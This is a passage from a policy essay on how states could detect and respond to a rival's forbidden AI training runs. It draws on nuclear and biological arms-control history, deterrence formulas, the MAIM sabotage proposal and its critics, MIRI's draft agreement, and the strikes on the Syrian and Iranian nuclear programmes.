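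These promises were a minimal form of cooperation. Neither side had to admit foreign inspectors or hand over data, but each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them the weapons covered by the agreements. The agreements also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise suspicions and the other could explain. The 1972 record therefore does not show how well surveillance works against a rival that rejects all rules. The United States and China have never had an arms-limitation treaty of this kind, and under parallel unilateral pledges neither would have promised not to conceal its facilities.

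The ban on concealment had a large exception. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a state that had always assembled something under a roof could continue. This worried the American delegation enough that it issued a separate statement stressing that the ban applied to submarines in dock. A similar exception in an AI agreement would probably let Chinese operators keep enclosing their substations, as they already do.

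Later treaties made national surveillance more effective. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists several such rules. Some required states to keep missiles in specified places, to give different types distinguishing features, or to open roofs so that satellites could see inside. The START I treaty banned encryption of the data that missiles transmit during test flights, apart from 11 exceptions a year. None of these rules requires on-site inspectors. A government that refused to let foreigners into its data centres might still agree to leave cooling equipment in the open or to give notice before roofing over a new building.

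### Three violations and a false alarm

Baker finds the record of treaties that relied only on national technical means hard to interpret. The superpowers accused each other of several violations of these treaties, but neither alleged massive cheating on one in force. Individual cases are more informative, including some where the treaty had few or no verification rules.

| Case | What observers could not see | What revealed it | How long it took | What followed |
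|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The radar's purpose | Satellite images | About 4 years from the start of construction | Soviet admission 6 years later, then dismantling |
| Soviet biological weapons | The work inside laboratories | An accident, then a defector | 4 and 14 years after the ban took effect | Partial access and a Russian admission |
| Russia's INF missile | The missile's true range and launcher | Monitoring of flight tests, with other intelligence | About 5 years from the first tests | Russian denial, and the end of the treaty |
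| Iraq, 2002 | That the programmes had ended | A search after the invasion | About 2 years from the mistaken assessment | A war on a false premise |

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best evidence that satellites can detect violations. A large radar deep inside a country could help to guide missile defences, so the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a state's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American analysts found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, a use that the parties had exempted from their limit on large radars. They let American congressmen visit in 1987, and two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The dispute lasted six years, but the radar never went into operation,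 so detection was early enough to matter. The rule was easier to check because it covered the radar's position and direction, which satellites could see, and not only its purpose.

Biological weapons were far harder to detect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspections, while it was expanding a secret weapons programme in nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. For more than a decade, one of the world's best-funded intelligence services could observe the programme's buildings but not learn what people were doing inside. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected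 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an intermediate case. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to American officials, Russia flew a new missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and separately tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Only the two sets of tests together showed that Russia had a forbidden weapon. A training run divided among several sites would pose a similar problem, because each part might look permissible on its own.

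In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. It began to see the missile deployed about three years later and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate and gives most of the credit to national technical means, which seems right, since the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Baker also counts the case in favour of the treaty's verification system. That is fair as a judgement of detection but less so of overall success, because Russia deployed the missile even though the United States had detected it beforehand.

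American intelligence agencies made the opposite error in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on later official inquiries, report that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons. The analysts had relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders learned the extent of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Given this record of concealment, analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence.

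This reasoning is partly sound. How much reassurance a government should take from finding nothing depends on how likely its surveillance was to find something:

P(programme, given that nothing is found) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the government assigned to a secret programme beforehand, and d is the chance that its surveillance would have detected one. Suppose p is 50%. If d is 90%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a secret programme to about 9%. If d is only 20%, the probability falls only to about 44%. The analysts wrongly treated a suspicion that they could not rule out as a finding. A government searching for small AI sites will often be in the same position, because its surveillance would miss many of them, and it could make the same mistake.

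United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until November 2002, after the assessment. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Inspections could therefore correct a mistaken assessment only if the government that made it was willing to wait for the findings and believe them.

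Intelligence services and IAEA inspectors need each other. The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states declared. Baker reports that it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence services to find them. After Israel bombed a building in Syria, the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor. But intelligence services keep their methods secret and serve their own governments, so an inspection can persuade other countries when an accusation alone would not. Without inspectors, a state watching a rival's AI projects would have to find a hidden site and persuade its allies without independent confirmation.

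### When New START inspections stopped

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its end is a recent example of what a state can still know without inspections. Baker explains that inspectors had counted the warheads on missiles directly. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

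The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding most of its own data.

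American officials could still monitor Russia's forces. In their report to Congress on 2024, they judged that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but that it might have gone slightly above the warhead limit for part of the year. Plausibly, national surveillance that starts with a good inventory can still rule out a large violation as the inventory ages, but small ones become harder to rule out.

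The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Its ban on interfering with the other side's surveillance expired too, removing a legal protection for the satellites that were supposed to compensate for the missing inspectors. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads had already raised the same problem, because it had no verification rules of its own and depended on those of START I. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I had ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would cost too much. The cost of chips might likewise stop a rival from training AI models, but governments cannot count on that.

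### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Even though national surveillance leaves so much uncertain, a state that is complying with an agreement may not want inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspections that prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and they use a model of two states to show when it prevents an agreement.

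In the model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Without inspections, and leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold only if:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the effort. S is the most that the watching state can offer in return for compliance, G is what the cheater would gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that the cheater can expect to lose. It loses the reward if it succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if it fails and the other side notices.

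With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the watching state needs to detect at least 33% of attempts if each has a 10% chance of success. If that chance rises to 15%, it needs to detect at least 59%. Surveillance that was good enough for battleships, which took years to build, may therefore be far too weak for a training run that takes days.

Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they may also give the watching state more reason to attack or arm. An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In the model, surveillance can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, so the model cannot fully represent what happened over Iraq.

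Iraq illustrates the trade-off well. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials nevertheless took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. A rival might likewise keep inspectors out of its data centres for security reasons, so its refusal would be weak evidence that it was training a forbidden model.

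Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. But it is far from certain that better access would have prevented the invasion, because the United States invaded while inspectors were at work and reporting that they had found no revived nuclear programme.

Negotiators sometimes reduced the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that INF inspectors should be able to go almost anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections at their own secret sites either. The two sides later settled on much narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether departing missiles were of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones.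 American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they considered the risk acceptable.

### Daley's warning about AI verification

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to AI. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. He assumes that each country wants advance warning of the other's progress, and acknowledges that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

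To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might need data on chips, network traffic and how heavily the cluster is used. The same data could reveal how fast the monitored country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. A rival could also store records that seem harmless and extract more from them years later with more capable AI.

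Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand stricter verification, and stricter verification increases the fear of espionage. In 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, though neither number followed from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

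His remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the monitored state should be able to check this. He describes it as a conjecture when the adversary is a state. The missile-factory sensor suggests the idea can work for a physical object with a known shape. Negotiators also reached the INF Treaty by asking for less access, which shows that the cycle he describes is not inevitable. But much of what an AI facility would need to protect is software and data, and nobody has shown that a comparable device could keep these secret while measuring a training run.

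A state acting alone does not need filterable sensors, because it is not negotiating access. It still faces Daley's other question of how much uncertainty is acceptable. Before a pause begins, it has to decide how large a hidden run its intelligence services must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of the pause will always be able to describe a run that would escape detection.

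### Silo or laboratory?

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies on two dimensions that help to test the nuclear analogy. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range missiles in the 1970s were easy to distinguish and had few uses, which made them the best candidates for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe call the opposite case, technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used, a "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail. For a compute pause, outsiders would have to tell permitted from forbidden AI work, whether or not either is military.

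| Feature of AI facilities | Like a missile silo | Like a biological laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A large cluster needs megawatts of power and outdoor cooling | A small one fits in an ordinary building |
| Construction | A new site usually takes 18 to 30 months | An existing site needs no visible changes |
| Supply | A few companies make the critical parts | The same parts serve permitted uses |
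| Activity | Outsiders may be able to tell whether a site is running | They can't tell training from inference |
| Other users | Some sites may have a single owner and purpose | Many serve companies, scientists and armed forces together |

Daley places large AI clusters between the two, and the table supports this. Which comparison fits better depends largely on what the rule limits. Monitoring a limit on the size of new facilities would be much like monitoring SALT I in 1972. The published proposals mostly set limits in FLOP, so without inspectors they would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to SALT I.

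Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot settle how well arms control would work for AI, because their study covered 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors and the machinery for making them. They expected most of the excluded technologies to fall into the dead zone, but also thought states had seen little benefit in limiting them. Governments that came to fear advanced AI would have a stronger motive to look for a workable agreement.

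A small team can grow a dangerous microbe with common equipment but cannot yet train a frontier model that way, which helps a state watching for violations. However, a forbidden training run may never be exposed by an accident like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to the effect of a single violation. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,618 land-based launchers, so ten hidden ones would have added 0.6% and hardly changed the balance. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less careful monitoring than a limit of zero. A compute pause resembles a limit of zero, because one successful run could produce the model that the pause was meant to prevent. That violation would also be harder to reverse. The Soviet Union could take down the Krasnoyarsk radar after admitting that it violated a treaty, but a government that admits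 to a forbidden training run may already have copied the model to other sites. Outsiders could not reliably confirm that it had deleted every copy.

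## What could a state do after detecting a violation?

Since outsiders could not confirm that a rival had deleted a forbidden model, a response does most good if it interrupts the training run, or if the prospect of it keeps the rival from starting one. A government that weighs costs against benefits will not cheat if:

chance of timely detection × expected penalty > expected gain

The chance of a penalty depends on both detection and the watching state's willingness to act on what it finds. Suppose that state has an 80% chance of detecting a violation in time, but its rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that it would then respond. The rival therefore expects a 40% chance of a penalty. If the penalty is 60 units, the expected penalty is 24. This exceeds an expected gain of 20 from violating the pause, so the rival complies.

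Now suppose the rival expects to gain 1,000 units, because it thinks the forbidden model would give it lasting military superiority. A penalty of 60 units could not deter it even if detection and punishment were certain. If the chance of being detected and punished were 40%, the penalty would have to exceed 2,500 units.

In this version the rival keeps its gain even after the other side catches it. If a timely response also stops the project, the rival gains only when it escapes, and the condition becomes:

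p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

Here p is the chance that a violation is detected in time and met with a response. With a penalty of 60, p has to exceed 25% to deter a rival that would gain 20, and 94% to deter one that would gain 1,000. Stopping the project makes deterrence much easier, but deterrence still requires near-certain detection when the gain is very large.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a rival expects a 10% chance of punishment even if it complies, cheating in the first example raises that chance by only 30 percentage points. The extra expected penalty is then 18, which no longer outweighs the gain of 20.

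MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of a plan to deter AI development through threats of sabotage, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the violator worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance to accept very heavy losses to get it. However, leaders are often risk-averse, and a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the expected gain from cheating outweighs the expected loss.

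The gain from cheating may also be smaller than leaders fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, cheating would bring less power than the example of 1,000 units implies. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, explains that this may not help because governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are correct.

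Mueller adds that governments can deter with rewards as well as threats, for instance by agreeing to share technology. If a state loses a benefit worth 30 units when it first commits a violation, the penalty rises by 30. Withdrawing the benefit is also much less likely to start a war than attacking is.

### From a private question to an air strike

The table gives rough judgements about six responses, in order of severity, against a rival that has nuclear weapons.

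| Response | Evidence needed | Speed | Likely effect | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | A reasonable suspicion | Days | An explanation, a quiet halt or a denial | Low |
| Publication of evidence | Material that outsiders can check | Days to weeks | Diplomatic pressure | Low to moderate |
| Sanctions and chip denial | Enough to persuade allies | Weeks to agree, often years to take full effect | Slower growth, with existing chips unaffected | Moderate |
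| Resuming one's own training | Enough to persuade one's own leaders | Days to start, weeks or more to finish | A smaller advantage for the violator, and the end of the pause | Moderate to high |
| Sabotage | Detailed knowledge of the project | Fast only with long preparation | Delay | High |
| Military attack | Near-certainty about the site and its purpose | Hours to days once forces are ready | Destruction of known facilities | Very high |

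A private challenge lets the rival explain itself or stop without public humiliation. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could carry such a message. But a challenge also reveals which site the challenger has found. The long dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm because the radar was unfinished. But a cluster that needs 29 days for a forbidden run would finish well before such a dispute ended, so the challenge would need a deadline of days.

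Publicizing a violation works best against companies, which may lose foreign customers and suppliers. A secret military project has few of either. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Two governments that had only made parallel pledges would have no such agreement and no inspections to make stricter.

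Chip denial is a weaker threat against China than it would be against most countries, because the United States already withholds its most advanced AI chips. Offering to relax these controls might give Washington more leverage than threatening to tighten them. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many Western manufacturers need. Above all, sanctions leave the rival's installed chips running, so they could slow a project that needs years of new hardware but would hardly affect a training run that takes a month.

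A state could resume its own training without any other state's agreement. With a million H100-equivalents available for training, it could pass 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, while a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need 290 days. If the state discovered the cluster within the first eight months of the hidden training run and began at once, it could still finish first. It would need to have kept enough chips running and a research team ready, which many advocates of a pause would dislike. A slower response would give the violator more time to gain ground. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

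Whether it makes sense for a state to respond by matching the rival's training depends on why it wanted a pause. Matching reduces the danger if the state feared that the rival would dominate it, but a second project adds to the danger if the state feared that nobody could control the resulting AI.

Sabotage ranges from interference with software to physical damage, and the state behind it can sometimes deny responsibility. MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and could return to an earlier one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises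 are a small sample. Delay can still be useful if a state uses the time, for instance to build a coalition behind sanctions.

### Who has to be convinced

How much evidence a government should demand depends on what a mistake would cost. If a response would prevent the harm from a violation, the government should use it once the probability that the rival is cheating exceeds:

cost of a wrongful response ÷ (cost of a wrongful response + cost of ignoring a real violation)

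Suppose ignoring a real violation would do 20 units of harm. If a mistaken private challenge would do 1 unit, about a 5% chance of a violation is enough to justify making one. If a mistaken attack would do 180 units, the government should be at least 90% sure before attacking. But if its leaders think a missed violation would do them 10,000 units of harm, the same attack seems justified at less than 2%. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how a fearful state may strike on weak evidence because it expects retaliation to be less bad than lasting domination by its rival.

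The formula also overstates the case for force because it leaves out the chance that the attack fails. If an attack has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, its expected benefit halves, and the probability required to justify it rises.

A government that is sure of a violation may still need to persuade its allies, since most responses work better with their support. Persuading them can mean disclosing how it knows. The rival can use a photograph taken inside a data centre to identify the few people who could have taken it, and an intercepted message to work out which channel to close. The government may then lose its best source just when it needs to find out whether the rival has stopped. If it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to take its word, and many remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

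The dispute over Russia's INF missile shows how long secrecy can delay a joint response. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not name the missile until late 2017, and NATO's members formally endorsed the accusation only in December 2018. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, American diplomats showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites within days of announcing their discovery. The Soviet Union already knew that American aircraft took such pictures, so publishing them revealed little to it, and experts abroad could recognise what they showed.

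A government could safely publish commercial satellite images of a data centre, but they would be weak evidence on their own because they could not show a forbidden training run. It could also privately brief a few allies on what its informants say happens inside. Together, these might be enough for sanctions if the allies with the most control over chip production, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, trusted the briefing.

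Daley suggests handling disputes about what verification technology can detect through a jointly trusted panel that keeps its methods secret but publishes its conclusions and its range of uncertainty. Experts from several allied or neutral countries could assess an accusation in the same way. The accused state would probably reject their verdict, but other governments would have more to rely on than one intelligence service's word. A short training run would end before the panel finished its assessment.

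### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence policy centred on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this and therefore holds back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

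Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence could overpower everyone else, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would want to stop it. They argue that rivals could do so because frontier AI depends on large, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains and on companies with poor security. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions, from espionage and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss the ladder in advance, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

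The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it is complete, rather than on retaliating after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that MAIM therefore works even if the victim cannot prove who sabotaged its project.

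Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, is the most developed proposal for restraining a rival that has agreed to nothing. It differs from a compute pause because it lets states keep developing AI up to some dangerous point. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect violations and stop them. They hope the threat of sabotage would eventually push states towards inspections.

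### What the critics say, and the replies

Arnold objects that states cannot see rivals' progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that it had trained cheaply. A breakthrough might come faster than analysts can recognise it, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. A state could also spread false information to make its progress look slower. Espionage adds a further risk because a spy who monitors a rival's AI project can also steal from it, and the rival may treat any spying as an attempt to overtake it.

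Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but a policy of sabotage makes the consequences of a mistaken assessment more serious. A compute pause avoids one of Arnold's problems, because the watching state does not have to judge how capable a model is to decide whether training it broke a rule about compute. The state still has to tell training from inference.

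Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line, the act that would trigger a response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has one, since everybody recognises a nuclear attack. Three of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The other four conditions are that the threatening state is credibly able to carry out its threat, that it is credibly willing to do so, that the penalty outweighs the gain, and that the opponent responds to incentives.

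Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. MIRI considers this far too late. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Once the research is fully automated, a dangerous system might follow before anyone could respond. MIRI also finds the argument for transparency circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

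In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. The example shows that a vague line can deter, but the United States would certainly notice if its grid failed. It might never notice automated research in a Chinese data centre, and being unable to detect a violation is a more serious problem than leaving the line vague.

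Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised an objection that applies to the deterrence condition. They argue, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme a rival destroys. If sabotage adds no further penalty, a state might as well try. The penalty in the second formula is then close to zero, and a state gains from cheating whenever the chance of escape is worth more than what it gives up to make the attempt.

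Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that tries anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods. If it carried on after several milder acts of sabotage, its intentions would be clear enough for others to justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a means of delay, but much of RAND's point about deterrence still holds, because the additional penalty has to come from more escalatory attacks that extend beyond the AI project. MIRI warns that such attacks move the policy from denial towards punishment, with a much greater danger of uncontrolled escalation.

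In Arnold's account of how escalation might start, each side knows that it may be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that the threat is self-defence. But rival states might well disagree about who was making the bid. Mueller notes that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies lead, copy what they develop and try to apply it better.

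RAND's researchers have since suggested alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience rather than threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose discouraging attacks by making the American AI industry better able to survive them. This might stabilise a race, but it would make a pause harder to enforce, because the same measures would protect both permitted and forbidden data centres from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also caution that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. A state that might have to enforce a pause has to weigh the risk of attacks on its own data centres against the risk of being unable to stop a rival's.

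MIRI would keep deterrence but set the threshold for a response much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe these better than the progress of AI research. When others responded, the violator would still be far from a dangerous model and would have gained little, so a modest penalty would be more likely to suffice. However, states would give up some benefits of advanced AI.

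### Protective actions in MIRI's draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues turns this idea into a legal procedure. If there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence or is about to, members may take "protective actions", including cyber operations, chip seizures and military attacks on AI facilities. They may do so whether or not the target state has joined the agreement.

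The draft treats such actions as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use it as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The state that acts must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

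Both schemes end in the same kinds of force, but MAIM can operate without a treaty, and each state decides for itself when a rival has become too dangerous. MIRI's draft has a numerical threshold, inspectors who can check an accusation, and an agreed sequence of steps before force is used. The public explanation would reduce the risk that the target mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war, but a convincing explanation may reveal how the attacker learned of the violation.

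Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere, which is plausible for most third countries. If China or the United States is the violator, the coalition has lost one of its two leaders, and the other has to rely on a promise not to retaliate from a state that has just broken the agreement. Without a treaty, there is no such promise. The attacker could still follow the rest of the procedure by exhausting milder measures, limiting its targets and announcing when it will stop, but its rival would have no obligation to accept any of this as legitimate.

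### The Syrian reactor, 2007

Israel's attack on Syria's secret reactor is probably the best case for using force against a hidden facility. Syria began building the reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001, apparently with North Korean help. Satellites could photograph the building, but its outer walls and roof hid the features that would have identified it as a reactor. Israel became sure only in 2007, after its intelligence service obtained photographs from inside.

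The American and Israeli governments had much the same evidence but applied different standards of proof. The Americans agreed that the building was a reactor, but their intelligence agencies had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack on that basis and preferred diplomacy. Olmert did not want to wait until the reactor was running, when bombing it could have spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007.

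The reactor never operated, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not formally acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence let President Bashar al-Assad avoid admitting a loss. Secrecy helped prevent escalation but made the evidence less persuasive. The United States published some of the photographs seven months after the attack, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria insisted that the original had nothing to do with nuclear energy. IAEA inspectors visited once in 2008 and found traces of uranium, but Syria refused them further access, and the agency reached its cautious verdict only in 2011. The public record still does not account for the fuel the reactor would have used.

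Few AI projects would be as vulnerable as Al Kibar. Syria had apparently put years of work into one building that it could not quickly replace. A large data centre still under construction might be similar, and destroying it would delay the owner by many months. A state that had spread its chips over dozens of sites would lose much less from any single attack.

### The attacks on Iran, 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was larger and more dispersed. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. Three months earlier, the US Director of National Intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel claimed to have newer evidence of a secret effort but did not publish all of that evidence.

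The attacks did severe damage, but nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how long recovery would take. President Trump said the enrichment sites had been obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had set Iran back a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

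The fate of the stockpile was even more uncertain. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That quantity fits into a modest number of canisters, which Iran could have moved beforehand. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks. The attacks had destroyed machinery but also deprived outsiders of their best source of information about what was left.

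AI chips in a large data centre resemble the enrichment plants because an attacker can find them and the owner needs time to replace them. A trained model is more like the stockpile but is far easier to save, since its owner can copy it to another site before an attack. Force is therefore much more useful before a forbidden training run ends than afterwards. A rival that had never admitted inspectors could not retaliate by expelling them, but it would have a strong reason to hide its next project better.

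Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. Neither Iran nor Syria had nuclear weapons. According to Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a nuclear state that is coerced over something it considers vital can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. China or the United States could do this if the other bombed its data centres. Both governments know this, so of the six responses, military attack is the hardest to threaten credibly.

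## How long would it take to build the detection capability?

All of these responses, from a private challenge to an air strike, depend on finding the violation first. No government has announced a system for finding forbidden AI training, but parts of one exist. Commercial satellites photograph data centres, exporters file trade records, and intelligence agencies spy on foreign technology companies. A determined government could probably combine these into a basic system for monitoring large AI sites within a year or two. Recruiting informants inside secret projects, developing new sensors and gaining access to closed networks would take longer, and could fail however much the government spent.

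### How ready the methods are

Wasil and colleagues sorted their verification methods by how much more research each needs. They drew on the literature on AI and arms control and on informal interviews with experts, and they do not claim to have been systematic. Governments have already used whistleblowers, financial intelligence and satellite images for other purposes, and the United States already monitors semiconductor exports. Energy monitoring exists, but researchers have done little to connect it with data centres or training. Experts know how to inspect data centres and chip factories but have not settled which standards to enforce. Tracking and reporting devices built into chips still need hardware research.

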